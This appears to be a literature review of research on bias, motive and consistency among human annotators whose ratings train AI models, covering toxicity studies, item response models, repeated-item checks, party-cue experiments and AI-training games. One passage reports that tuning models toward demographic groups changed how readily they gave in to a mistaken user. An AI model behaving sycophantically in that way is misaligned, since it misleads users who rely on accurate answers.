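In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate a chatbot's answers to prompts about gender. Men rated the answers 18% less toxic and 21% less stereotypically biased than women did, but their ratings of helpfulness, sensitivity and emotional awareness did not differ significantly. Conservatives rated the answers 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than white participants did.

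The gender gap appears on the qualities where women most obviously have something at stake, as we would expect if the ratings were motivated. But every prompt was about gender, so the study cannot show whether men are also more lenient than women about insults to other groups, such as the elderly. Raters of the same gender did not agree much with one another either. Agreement about toxicity was 0.38 among both women and men, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

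These differences carry over to models trained on the ratings. When Ali and colleagues tuned seven models on one group's ratings at a time, models tuned on women's ratings were about 3.5 percentage points less toxic than those tuned on men's. Models tuned on liberals' ratings scored nearly 5 points higher on emotional awareness, as judged by another AI model, than those tuned on conservatives', and the gap was similar between models tuned on white participants' ratings and those tuned on Black participants'. How the researchers handled disagreement made a bigger difference. Training on every rating cut toxicity by 24 points, compared with 16 for training on the majority view.

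Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*, tuned four models towards 13 American demographic groups, using survey answers instead of ratings. On questions where the groups' most common answers differed, the most effective method raised how often a model chose its target group's answer from 29% to 41%. Tuning also changed how readily the models gave in to a mistaken user, even on trivia questions, and the changes varied with the target group. Tuning a model on a group's opinions can therefore change its behaviour on questions unrelated to those opinions.

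Ratings from a diverse public do not always allow a fair comparison between groups. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes PRISM as the most diverse open preference dataset. PRISM records how 1,500 people from 75 countries rated answers from 21 language models, according to *PRISM-X* (2026). But the participants wrote their own prompts, so two groups' ratings may differ because the groups asked about different things. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* also reports that standard training methods struggled to learn differences in values from the answers because they were so alike.

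DICES, another dataset, is better suited to comparing groups because many people judged the same items. It contains 990 conversations in which users tried to provoke a chatbot, and 173 annotators from the United States and India judged whether its last reply was safe. *SimBench* (2025) reports an average of 72 responses per question. With panels of that size, researchers can also examine differences within a group. *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (2024), which concerns AI-generated images, found that Black annotators as a whole did not agree with one another especially well, but Black annotators of similar age did. A gap between two broad groups may therefore come from one subgroup within one of them.

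### How much identity explains

By most estimates, annotators' traits account for a small share of the variance in their ratings. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated how harmful each of 150 requests to an AI system was, from 0 to 100. Their demographic and psychological traits accounted for 2.3% of the variance in ratings, or 6.9% when the statistical model included combinations of traits. The content of the requests accounted for 27%. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues, 2025) estimates that demographics account for about 8% of the variance in labels of sexism in tweets.

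Sap's correlation of −0.57 implies that racist beliefs account for 33% of the variance, which is not directly comparable with Li's 2.3%. Sap's figure covers only differences between people in their average ratings of five similar posts. Li's covers all the variation in single ratings of very different requests, and much of that variation comes from the requests themselves.

Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, reanalysed four datasets of offensive or hateful language. In two of them, no annotator trait had a reliable effect on its own. One of these was the corpus in which Giorgi and colleagues had found significant differences for 900 of 1,950 combinations of annotator and target. Different statistical methods probably explain much of the conflict. Annotators in that corpus labelled about 17 posts each, so three unusually strict Mormons would supply about fifty labels. A test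 that treats every label as independent would find a pattern among Mormons, even though the labels came from only three people. Maurer and colleagues avoided this by giving each annotator their own baseline. However, they used a much smaller part of the corpus and a method that shrinks weak effects towards zero, so they may have missed real differences.

They did find that the effect of age depended on ideology. Among conservatives, older people gave lower hate ratings than younger people, and among liberals they gave higher ones. These patterns would cancel out in an analysis of age alone. In a third dataset, Maurer and colleagues analysed two random halves of the annotators separately. Only about half of the effects appeared in both, so a correction based on one group of annotators may not work for another.

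Some of what researchers attribute to demographics may also come from differences between individuals. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) points out that several studies found demographics helpful for predicting labels but didn't check whether the annotator's ID number alone would predict them as well.

A small share of variance can still matter for training. Suppose a single trait divides annotators into two equal groups and accounts for the whole 2.3%. The groups' average ratings would differ by about 0.31 standard deviations. With a cut-off in the middle of the scale, one group would call 56% of items harmful and the other 44%.

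A small share also does not show that motives are weak. If a group leans one way on some items and the opposite way on others, the differences cancel in an overall estimate, and a motive common to all annotators produces no gap between groups.

### From a gap to a motive

Two of the comments that split Goyal's pools show how hard it is to interpret even a large gap. One said sarcastically that a suspect was not brown enough to count as a terrorist. All five control annotators called it toxic, and none of the five African American annotators did. The other, feigning innocence, remarked that a news story failed to mention that the killer was black and the victims white. All five African American annotators called that one toxic, and none of the control annotators did. Two explanations each fit all twenty votes. The African American annotators may have been quicker to recognise both the sarcasm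 and the insinuation, or they may have been siding with the comment that defended people like them and against the one that attacked them.

Annotators differ in experience as well as knowledge. Li and colleagues found that people who had encountered more toxicity online rated requests as more harmful, and these people may have a better idea of what such requests lead to.

Interviews with annotators show that their values and how they interpret the task matter too. Hettiachchi, Holcombe-James and colleagues, in *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations*, talked to nine crowd workers while they labelled tweets for hate speech against women. Several said that people should be free to say offensive things. One had come to expect from earlier tasks that true hate speech would involve something like a call to violence. Another said she would prefer to train the system to allow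 some leeway, which is a preference about how the system should behave as well as an opinion about a tweet.

The explanations do make different predictions if the texts vary enough. The table compares an annotator from the targeted group with an outsider.

| What sets the annotator apart | Attack on her group | Harmless text in her group's dialect | Attack by her group on a rival |
|---|---|---|---|
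| Knows the group's language | Flags more, mainly disguised attacks | Flags less | Little difference |
| Has suffered such abuse | Flags more | Little difference | Little difference, or flags more |
| Values civility over free speech | Flags more | Little difference | Flags more |
| Reads "toxic" more broadly | Flags more | Little difference | Flags more |
| Wants her group to come out well | Flags more, including fair criticism | Flags less | Flags less |

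Researchers study attacks on the annotator's own group most, but these are nearly useless for distinguishing between the explanations. The last column is more informative because only a motive predicts that she will excuse her own side. A gap that reverses when the target changes is therefore better evidence of a motive than even a large gap that stays in one direction.

The reversal in Sap's data is suggestive, but it has other possible explanations, because anti-Black posts and AAE posts differ in much more than their target. The AAE posts in the second study could also contain swearing, and conservatives in the first study had found plain swearing more offensive than liberals did. The reversal almost disappeared for AAE posts without swearing. Swearing cannot be the whole explanation, since it had no detectable effect on ratings of racism in the first study, and conservatives in the second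 study also rated AAE posts as more racist. Sap and colleagues suggest that some people count any mention of race as racist, which would mean that annotators understood the word differently. Ignorance of the dialect seems less likely to be the main cause, because Black and white annotators rated AAE posts similarly. But the first study had only about 80 Black workers, and many white Americans may know the dialect well.

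A cleaner test would use insults that everybody understands, swap only the name of the group, and have members of both groups rate both versions. It would also need neutral items to control for how strict each annotator is in general.

Disagreement that clusters on unclear items is weak evidence of motivated labeling, because honest annotators also disagree most about those items. If Kunda is right, motivated labels should cluster there too. Li and colleagues found more disagreement about requests of middling to fairly high harm, which fits both explanations.

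Guesses about what a group wants can also be badly wrong. In a separate study of 109 workers, Hettiachchi and colleagues found that right-leaning workers labelled 42% of tweets as hate speech against women, while left-leaning workers labelled only 29%. Anyone who assumed that conservatives would play down abuse of women would have predicted the reverse. Researchers could easily invent a motive afterwards to fit either result, so for a fair test they have to state the expected direction before anyone sees the labels.

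It can also help to ask annotators separately about harm to themselves and harm to others. Once they have a place to record a personal reaction, it is less likely to affect their judgment of what others would find harmful. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) describes a dataset in which annotators from 30 demographic groups answered both questions about AI-generated images. On average, they gave lower ratings for harm to themselves.

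### Why beliefs predict labels better than demographics

Demographic categories are crude stand-ins for what people think. White Americans include people at both ends of the racist beliefs scale, so a comparison by race averages over most of the differences that matter. Across the datasets that Maurer and colleagues analysed, the annotator traits that had reliable effects of their own were attitudes. How much annotators cared about protecting the vulnerable had an effect in one dataset. Whether they thought the comment should be removed and whether they were fine with seeing it had effects in another.

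That last result also shows the weakness of such predictors, because someone who thinks a comment should be removed has practically called it toxic already. As a question gets closer to the label itself, it predicts the label better but explains less. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (2025) found that written descriptions of people's values carry more information about their ratings than demographics do. But when a language model writes those descriptions from examples of a person's ratings, the comparison partly uses labels to predict labels.

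The same problem affects Sap's main result. The racist beliefs scale partly measures whether people deny racial inequality. One of the five anti-Black posts says that racism against Black people is not a big deal, and another denies that white people get special benefits. A worker who agrees with those claims on the questionnaire is unlikely to call them racist when they appear in a post. Some of the −0.57 therefore reflects people giving the same opinion twice. Workers also filled in the questionnaire after rating the posts, and may have wanted to seem consistent.

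The way people habitually answer questions can also produce correlations. Hettiachchi and colleagues found that workers who scored higher on benevolent sexism, roughly the belief that women need men's protection, labelled more tweets as hate speech (a correlation of 0.48). These workers may have felt protective of the women in question, or they may simply tend to say yes, whether the question is about women in general or a particular tweet.

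Researchers could avoid some of this by measuring beliefs weeks before the labelling, with questions that share no content with the texts. If beliefs still correlated with the labels, they would be a more plausible cause of them, though other factors, such as upbringing or the news a person follows, could still have shaped both. Also, a person who honestly thinks racial inequality has ended may get the same score on the belief questions as one who badly wants it to have ended.

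## Neutral control items and repeated items

Researchers who see an annotator's labels on only one contested topic can mistake general strictness or inattention for motivated judgment. *LimitBias! Measuring Worker Biases in the Crowdsourced Collection of Subjective Judgments*, by Hube, Fetahu and Gadiraju, describes an earlier study in which crowd workers judged how politically biased some statements were. Conservatives saw more bias than moderates did at both ends of the political spectrum, so they were probably stricter in general and not just harder on the other side.

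Neutral control items expose habits like these, because the habits persist when the annotator has no stake. Repeated items, which put the same text in front of her twice, help to show whether she had an opinion to report at all. Each kind of annotator should leave a different pattern:

| Annotator | Neutral items | Contested items | Same contested item twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless | Many errors | Errors in both directions | Often contradicts herself |
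| Strict | Low scores | Low scores for both sides | Consistent |
| Has no opinion on the contested topic | Ordinary | No clear lean | Often contradicts herself |
| Motivated | Ordinary | Leans one way | Consistent |
| Sincerely believes one side, with no motive | Ordinary | Leans one way | Consistent |

The last two rows are identical. Control items can rule out carelessness and general strictness, but what remains may be an honest belief.

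### Building items that match

A control item should differ from the contested item in the annotator's stake and in as little else as possible. The easiest way to write one is to take a contested item and change the topic. If one of two answers about rent caps misreports a study in its last paragraph, one of the two matching answers about recycling should do the same. A pilot with people who have no stake in either topic can then show whether the two errors are equally easy to miss. The errors should also appear equally often in answers on each side. If they always appear in answers that support rent caps, annotators who miss them by skimming will seem to favour rent caps.

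No topic is neutral for everyone, though. Recycling may work as a neutral topic when comparing tenants with landlords, but not if some of them work for a waste company. Researchers also can't always tell whether an item is neutral by reading it. *Activating the Annotator* (2026) uses posts that its researchers consider hateful but that read like policy concerns or cultural commentary. The posts contain no slurs, and a reader who doesn't know the background would not flag them. A researcher could easily pick such a post as a control item without realising that it attacks some of the annotators.

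In the same study, annotators rated from 1 to 5 how relevant their identity or experience felt to each post. Researchers could check that control items are neutral by asking this question about every candidate item in a pilot and keeping only those that all groups rate low. Annotators should answer it after labeling the item, since thinking about their identity may change how they judge the text.

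Researchers should also compare the groups' labels on the control items, but finding no significant difference is only weak evidence that an item is neutral. If 100 people from each group make one choice and opinion is evenly split, chance alone can produce a gap of up to about 14 percentage points. With 1,000 people from each group, the gap can still reach about 4 points. A small gap does little harm if it comes from a general habit, because the subtraction in the tenant and landlord example removes it. But if the groups have a hidden stake in the control items, the subtraction also removes part of the motive's effect, which the researchers are trying to detect.

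### The skin cream and the gun ban

The best-known experiment of this kind is in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government* (Kahan, Peters and colleagues, 2017). The researchers gave 1,111 American adults a small table of results from a fictional experiment and asked what the results showed. In one version, the table gave the number of patients whose rashes got better or worse with and without a new skin cream. In another, the same numbers were for cities where crime fell or rose with and without a ban on carrying concealed handguns. On each topic, the researchers also swapped the column headings for some participants, so that the same numbers showed harm instead of benefit.

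The researchers chose numbers that would mislead. In an invented example that misleads in the same way, 200 cream users got better and 80 got worse, while 100 non-users got better and 20 got worse. More users got better than got worse, and more users than non-users got better, so the cream seems to work. But only 71% of users improved, compared with 83% of non-users. The problem in the study also required comparing proportions, and 59% of the participants got it wrong.

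On the skin cream question, liberals and conservatives did about equally well, and more numerate people did better. In the top tenth for numeracy, 75% answered correctly. On the gun ban question, only 57% of that group did, and people did better when the correct answer suited their politics. Among partisans with low numeracy, those whose side the data supported were 25 percentage points (±10) more likely to read the table correctly than those whose side it contradicted. Among highly numerate partisans, the gap was 45 points (±14).

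Kahan and colleagues infer that numerate people looked past the obvious reading mainly when they disliked it. If so, a high score on neutral items shows that an annotator can judge carefully, but not that she will do so when a careful reading would hurt her side. A developer who hires people for their scores on neutral items may get capable annotators who are no less partisan.

The larger gap among numerate people is the less secure finding. The difference between the two gaps is 20 points with a margin of error of 16, so the true difference could be quite small. Attempts to replicate the larger gap have had mixed results, and *Bayesian or biased?* found that analytic thinkers came closer to an unbiased standard. The more useful result for checking labels is that the partisan gap appeared on the gun ban but not on the skin cream.

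That comparison still has a weakness, because the two topics differ in what people believe as well as in what they want. Many participants presumably thought they knew whether gun bans reduce crime, but nobody had an opinion about a fictional skin cream. A better control topic would be one where people have firm expectations but don't care about the answer, such as whether fertiliser makes tomatoes grow faster. If participants misread tables about tomatoes in the same one-sided way, belief alone could explain the gun-ban result.

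Each participant also saw only one table, so the experiment can show a tendency in the group but not which individuals were motivated. Annotators usually label many items, so researchers can look for bias in each one.

### Separating strictness from a lean

People who design exams have a similar problem. A maths question about sailing may be harder for pupils who have never seen a boat, even if they are just as good at maths as their classmates. When people at the same general level respond differently to a particular item because of their group, test designers call it differential item functioning. A check for it in labels has four steps:

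1. Choose anchor items that every group should treat alike, which can be the neutral control items.
2. Use each annotator's labels on the anchors to estimate how strict she is in general.
3. Predict from her strictness how she will label the contested items.
4. Test whether one group's labels depart from the predictions by more than chance would allow.

In practice a single statistical model can do all of this at once. Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing Annotator Identity Sensitivity via Item Response Theory*, used one on a collection of 50,000 social media comments. About 10,000 annotators had answered ten questions about the comments they saw, such as how disrespectful a comment was or whether it called for genocide. For any two neighbouring points on a rating scale, the model is

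log(chance of the higher rating / chance of the lower) = θ − δ − α − τ

- θ is how hateful the comment is.
- δ is how extreme the question is. It is high for genocide and lower for disrespect.
- α is the annotator's general reluctance to give high ratings.
- τ is how hard it is to move up to that particular point on the scale.

To test whether an annotator rates comments aimed at a particular group differently, researchers add a term to the model that applies only to those comments. If the term is 0.35, her odds of choosing the higher rating are 1.42 times those expected from her general strictness, so a 50% chance becomes 59%.

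The model doesn't require many people to rate the same comment, which helps here because comments in this collection had about four annotators each, according to *Semantic Gradients Interactions in SSD* (2026). It also doesn't require known correct ratings. *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes* (2021) used a simpler related model, usually used to score ability, to measure each annotator's tendency to see hate.

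Sachdeva and colleagues compared 4,276 annotators' ratings of comments aimed at Black people and at white people. The median Black annotator's odds of giving a higher rating were 1.42 times as high when a comment targeted Black people, with the other terms held equal. The figure for the median white annotator was 0.97, or almost no lean. Both groups included individuals who leaned in each direction. Race had the largest effect, but the statistically clearest difference was between liberals and conservatives, with liberals more sensitive to attacks on Black people.

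When the researchers estimated a lean for each person, most were indistinguishable from zero, which isn't surprising because these annotators had rated no more than about six such comments each on average. In a third analysis, which covered eight racial categories, annotators from most groups were more likely to see hate in comments aimed at their own group. The effect was statistically significant for white, Black, Asian and Middle Eastern annotators.

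These leans are not necessarily motivated. Sachdeva and colleagues avoid the word "bias" because the comments have no agreed correct rating, and they generally welcome the extra sensitivity of groups that face a lot of hate. Those groups may recognise insults that others miss. Similar differences also appear where annotators have no obvious stake. *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers* (2021) found that patterns of answers about hate speech varied with annotators' age and personality, including extraversion.

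The comparison also included no neutral comments. A Black annotator who is unusually strict about attacks on Black people can therefore get the same score as one who is unusually lenient about attacks on white people. Neutral comments would distinguish the two, but they would not reveal a lean that all annotators share. If everyone excuses attacks on some group, the model scores those comments as less hateful and shows no lean. Only items whose severity is known from another source, such as the same insult with the group's name swapped, could reveal it.

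### Using the other side as the control

Hube and colleagues used a different approach that does not need a neutral topic. They chose ten controversies, such as abortion and capital punishment, and for each one picked two opinionated statements in favour of a central claim and two against it. Crowd workers followed a guideline with examples to label each statement "biased" or "neutral", and could also answer "I don't know". Afterwards, the workers reported their own opinion on each topic. A worker who thinks everything is biased will label both sides that way, while a worker who favours one side will label its statements "biased" less often.

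The full study, published in 2019, found that workers were more likely to call a statement neutral when they agreed with it, as the researchers had predicted. Workers with strong opinions also tended to produce biased labels. Both patterns appeared even though workers were asked to judge the wording by fixed rules, not to say who was right.

Few people feel strongly about all ten controversies, so the design also lets the topics a worker doesn't feel strongly about serve as her neutral items, even if other workers find them contentious. But the design can't separate motive from belief. One statement describes abortion as the murder of a human baby, and someone who sincerely believes that may see it as a plain description, whether or not she wants it to be true.

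### Asking the same question twice

Many labels may not reflect a firm opinion. In an experiment in *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), 50 people compared pairs of chatbot answers and explained their choices. Four times per person, the explanation page presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen. They noticed only 9% of these swaps, and some praised the answer they had rejected. Poor memory and trust in the website may explain part of this, since the page did not show the other answer for comparison. But in earlier research that Wu cites, people noticed between a third and a half of swaps involving their own moral and political views, so opinions about chatbot answers seem to be weaker.

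Ghafouri and colleagues looked for weak opinions in PRISM and PluriHarms, two datasets from the previous section, by finding cases where one annotator had rated nearly the same thing twice. They counted a pair of ratings as inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points out of 100. In PluriHarms, 36% of these pairs were inconsistent. In PRISM, the figure was 20% in the main analysis but 55% in a robustness check on a much larger set of pairs, so it's hard to say how common the problem is.

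PRISM also contained 44 cases in which an annotator gave clearly different scores to exactly the same exchange. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that in 25 of these the annotator had no real opinion, and all 25 involved greetings, thanks or simple factual questions. On subjects that involve values, they thought annotators more likely had opinions but approached the text differently each time. One person scored a chatbot's noncommittal reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and later at 54, perhaps seeing it first as balanced and then as evasive. The researchers relied partly on subject matter to decide which cases lacked an opinion, which makes the split between subjects less striking. Still, it suggests that if neutral control items are too dull, their labels may be close to random.

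PluriHarms had no exact repeats, but it had three pairs of requests for the same thing in different words. When an annotator rated both requests in a pair, the two ratings differed by more than 30 points 17% of the time. One person rated a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor 100 for harm and a reworded version 0. However, annotators on average rated the first wording about 15 points more harmful. That wording included "ignoring alarms", so some of them may have thought it was a worse request.

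### What happens when developers filter for consistency

Ghafouri and colleagues then tested what would happen if a developer kept only the more consistent half of the PluriHarms annotators. They needed a measure of consistency that did not depend on repeated items. For each annotator, they divided the variation in ratings of requests on one theme, such as self-harm, by the variation expected in a random batch of that person's ratings. Someone who rates everything on a theme alike gets a low ratio and counts as consistent.

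The more consistent half of the pool rated requests 13 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half. The paper presents this gap as the shift in mean ratings that filtering causes, but dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about 6.6 points if both halves rated equally many requests.

Filtering also changed which requests counted as harmful. The researchers repeatedly drew five annotators for each request and took the majority verdict, with 50 as the cut-off. They report that filtering reversed the verdict on 18.6% of requests. Their appendix lists 17 reversals when only the consistent half votes and 11 when only the inconsistent half does. Seventeen of the 150 requests is 11%, and both counts together are nearly 19%, so the 18.6% may combine them. By either count, the choice of annotators matters a good deal when only five people vote.

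It is less clear that the filtered verdicts are better. Requests within a theme can differ greatly in how dangerous they are, so a careful annotator will give them more varied ratings. Someone who scores every request about self-harm near 100 will look very consistent. Ratings that close to the top of the scale have little room to vary, which could explain part of the link between consistency and strictness. Ghafouri and colleagues say nobody yet knows whether this kind of filtering improves reward models.

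### Why a steady motive passes

An annotator with a motive usually still has it when she sees an item again, just as an annotator with her own interpretation of "helpful" will interpret the word the same way.

A motive can make an annotator look more reliable. Suppose she finds two answers equally good and has no stake in which one wins. She picks each half the time, so her two choices on a repeated pair match 50% of the time. If a motive adds 2 to the log-odds of her picking one answer, she picks it 88% of the time, and her choices match 79% of the time. A developer who drops annotators for contradicting themselves would be more likely to drop her without the motive than with it.

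This matters most for close pairs, where a motive can most easily change the choice. Errors on these pairs may also be especially damaging. When Wu reversed 30% of the labels in a training set, the reward model lost almost all of its signal if the reversed labels came from the closest pairs, but kept most of it if they came from the clearest ones.

Repeated items can reveal a motive that is present only some of the time. If a company starts paying a bonus for one kind of answer halfway through a project, annotators' later choices may contradict their earlier ones. Repeats can also reveal the strain that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suspect shifts labels over time, as long as annotators give the two ratings under different conditions.

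A repeated item can reveal a steady motive only if the second version favours the opposite side. An annotator might first see an answer that misreports a study in favour of rent caps, and much later a version that misreports it against them, with the wording otherwise as similar as possible. If she regularly catches the error only when it hurts her side, carelessness or general strictness can't explain the pattern. It still doesn't prove a motive, because she may be checking some claims more closely only because her beliefs make them surprising.

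These checks take more labels per person than many projects collect. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend that ordinary repeats make up 5–8% of each annotator's items, with at least 15 to 20 repeats per person and at least 20 other items between the two showings. At the 5% rate, each annotator would have to label 300 to 400 items. Even then, the estimate of self-agreement is rough, since someone who truly agrees with herself 80% of the time could easily score 65% or 95% on 20 repeats.

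## Experiments that vary the source shown or the annotator's stake

With control items and repeated items, researchers look for traces of an annotator's existing interests in her labels. An experimenter can instead keep the wording the same and randomly vary something else, such as the name attached to a text or what the annotator gains if one answer wins. If the labels then change, the wording cannot be the reason. Whether a motive is the reason depends on what else the annotator could infer from what was varied.

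### Party names on the same sentence

Political scientists have long used human coders to classify sentences from party manifestos, which is much like labelling texts for an AI. In *The Impact of Party Cues on Manual Coding of Political Texts*, Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer (2017) gave ten coders 200 statements about immigration from Austrian election manifestos. They removed the real party names and randomly attached those of the Greens, the Social Democrats, the centre-right People's Party or the radical-right Freedom Party, so that a statement might begin "We Greens". Some statements carried no name. The coders marked each statement as positive or negative towards immigration, or as neutral or unclear.

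Only the names of the parties at either end of the spectrum had a detectable effect. *Bias in LLMs as Annotators* (Vallejo Vera and Driggers, 2024) reanalysed the 2,000 labels and found that the Greens' name roughly tripled the odds of a more favourable label. It raised the chance of a "positive" label by 22 percentage points, mostly in place of "neutral". The Freedom Party's name cut the odds of a more favourable label by more than half. The original abstract reverses the direction of this effect, but the coefficients are clear. The estimated effect of the Social Democrats' name was zero, but the margin of error ran from a fall of a third in the odds to a rise of about 50%, so a moderate effect could have gone undetected.

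Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer suggest that coders relied on the party name when a statement was ambiguous. Their online appendix gives this limited support. If anything, the Greens' name influenced coders less on ambiguous statements than on clearly negative ones, though the difference was not significant. But the same amount of influence changes more labels in close cases, so Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer may be right that the labels changed mostly on ambiguous statements.

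### When a name is evidence

One of the statements reads, in English, "We stand for a modern and objective immigration policy." On its own, this could be for or against immigration. Suppose a coder thinks that four in five vague statements from the Greens favour immigration and only one in five from the Freedom Party do. If she can't tell from the wording, she should be 80% confident that the statement is favourable when the Greens' name is on it and 20% confident when the Freedom Party's is. This holds even if she dislikes both parties or has no opinion of either.

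That sentence did come from a Green manifesto, so a coder who used the Greens' name as a clue would have been right. Most of the other statements carried a false party name, but the coders presumably didn't know that. If their task was to record what the sentence says by itself, a shift of 22 points is an error, but if it was to record what the party means, they would have been wrong to ignore the name. Either way, the name changed q, the coder's honest belief, and we need not assume that it changed her stake.

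Vallejo Vera and Driggers have the best evidence that a cue can change labels without a motive. They gave four language models, two from OpenAI and two from Meta, the same statements and instructions that human coders had received. Each model saw every statement with each party name and with none. The models' labels shifted in the same directions as the human coders' labels, but by more. All four party names had an effect. In the analysis most like the one for human coders, the Greens' name raised the chance of a "positive" label by 46 points. An analysis that ignores differences between statements gives 14 points, so the estimate depends heavily on the statistical method. The models also date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

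The models had no party and gained nothing from any label. Their cue effect more likely arose because the text they were trained on mentions the Freedom Party mostly alongside hostility to immigration. The human coders may still have been motivated. Some of the training text contains partisan judgments, and a model can reproduce the results of other people's motives. But a large cue effect can evidently arise in an annotator with nothing at stake, so the effect alone is poor evidence of motive in people. Because models can show the effect too, replacing human annotators with them may not remove party bias.

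A better test would compare coders with different politics. If a party name works only as evidence, Green voters and Freedom Party voters who know the parties equally well should shift their labels by the same amount. The question would have to change too, because a Green voter might want a Green statement to look either more favourable to immigration or more moderate. She presumably wants it to look well argued. But asking coders how well argued it is would raise the objection that Tappin, Pennycook and Rand made about party endorsements, that people may honestly trust their own party more.

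### Telling annotators who wrote a tweet

The same ambiguity affects a proposal for fairer labels. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, asked crowd workers whether tweets were offensive to them and whether the tweets could offend anyone. The 1,351 tweets included many in African American English. One group saw only the tweets. A second group also saw the dialect a computer program had assigned to each tweet. A third was told to consider the author's likely race, based on that dialect. Five workers from each group judged every tweet.

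Workers who saw only the tweets marked tweets in African American English as possibly offensive to someone in 42.5% of their labels, compared with 33% for workers who saw the dialect and 30% for those who considered race. The share of labels marking a tweet as offensive to the worker personally fell from 27% to 18% when workers considered race. It fell to 23% when they saw the dialect, but that change was not significant.

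One explanation is that the extra information corrected honest mistakes. A word that is an insult in one dialect can be a greeting in another, and three quarters of the workers were white. But Sap and colleagues also point out that people are motivated not to seem prejudiced, which could have influenced the answers. Telling workers about the author may therefore also have given them a stake in how their answers made them look. Some may have done what they thought the researchers wanted, since the instructions asked them to think about race.

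Including tweets that speakers of the dialect find abusive would help separate these explanations. Workers who had only learned what the words mean should become more lenient about harmless tweets but stay strict about abusive ones, while workers worried about looking prejudiced should become more lenient about both.

### Choices that train an AI

An experimenter can change only what happens to annotators' judgments afterwards, which avoids giving them information about the text. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023), in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, did this with the ultimatum game, in which refusing an offer leaves both players with nothing. Each participant received 24 offers of $1 to $6 out of $10, some supposedly from people and some from an AI.

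The first experiment had 213 participants after exclusions. The researchers told 110 of them that their choices would train an AI they would meet in a later session, and told the other 103 nothing about training. The participants training the AI refused more offers of $3 or less. The reported test statistics imply a gap of about 0.36 standard deviations. The groups did not differ on offers of $4 or more.

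These participants may have refused low offers only to get better offers for themselves later. To test this, the researchers recruited 339 people for the second experiment and added a group who knew that only other people would meet the AI. This group refused about as many low offers as the people who expected to meet the AI themselves. Both groups refused more than the control group, by between 0.6 and 0.7 standard deviations.

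Participants did give up money, but very little. The computer picked one of the 24 offers at random and paid the participant 5% of it if they had accepted it. If each amount came up equally often, refusing every low offer cost about five cents on average. Treiman and colleagues acknowledge that larger rewards might have changed the result, because people accept more unfair offers when more money is involved.

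The design also can't rule out that the training groups acted differently because a picture of a webcam made them feel watched, rather than because they were training an AI. They saw the picture in every round, with a reminder that the offer would train an AI, while the control group saw neither. People who feel watched may be keener to act on principle. Showing the picture to everyone would test this explanation.

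Participants also did not know how the AI would learn. A participant could have thought that her refusals would teach it to make better offers, to refuse bad offers itself, or to maximize its own earnings. So even if she refused offers to teach the AI something, the researchers cannot tell what she thought she was teaching it.

### Habit, intuition or calculation

Treiman and colleagues (2024), whose experiments each had roughly 200 to 300 people, invited participants back and told them their choices would no longer train an AI. Those who had trained one the first time still behaved differently from those who had not. The researchers think these participants had formed a habit.

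Participants kept refusing low offers after there was nothing left to teach the AI. Either teaching was never their only reason, or they continued after that reason was gone. This complicates experiments that add and remove a stake for the same annotator, because the stake may still affect labels collected after it ends. Comparing separate groups of annotators, or collecting the labels without a stake first, is safer.

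Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025), in *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*, examined whether people deliberate when their choices train an AI. In these three experiments, the AI would later respond to offers made by the participants or by other people. Participants who would later make offers to the AI could earn the most by accepting low offers, because they would get some money immediately and train the AI to accept low offers from them. Participants refused unfair offers anyway, and the researchers concluded that they relied more on intuition than on deliberation.

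Research on the ordinary game offers some support for that reading. *Cognitive reflection predicts the acceptance of unfair ultimatum game offers* found that, among 306 people, those who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking accepted more offers. But someone who wants an AI that refuses unfair offers can think hard and still refuse them. The 2025 experiments provide evidence against participants carefully steering the AI to earn more money, but much less evidence about whether they were carefully steering it toward fairness, which is the kind of steering that should concern a developer who collects labels on moral questions.

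### Fairer choices when roles may swap

Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Intergenerational Responsibility*, used more money and found that people cared less about the AI's effect on others. They paired up 322 students in Frankfurt and gave one student in each pair, the dictator, 30 choices between two ways of dividing money with her partner, the receiver. The selfish option always paid the dictator at least as much as the other. An algorithm trained on the 30 choices then made a 31st choice for her. The experimenters paid out one of her own choices and the algorithm's choice, so the training mattered as much to her earnings as all her direct choices together.

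The 161 dictators worked under five sets of rules. "Conflicting choices" in the table are those where one option paid the dictator more and the other paid the receiver more.

| Rules | Selfish share, all choices | Selfish share, conflicting choices |
|---|---|---|
| The algorithm decides only for the current pair | 70% | 66% |
| It also learns from her choices when deciding for a future pair | 71% | 68% |
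| As above, and she later receives half of what the future dictator gets from it | 73% | 73% |
| As above, but with a 50% chance of half the future receiver's payoff instead | 59% | 48% |
| Current pair only, with a 50% chance that the algorithm's payoffs are swapped | 64% | 58% |

Telling dictators that their choices would affect future strangers did not detectably change how selfish they were, and neither did giving them a share of the future dictator's money. They became clearly less selfish when they had a share in the future pair's money and might end up with the receiver's part of it.

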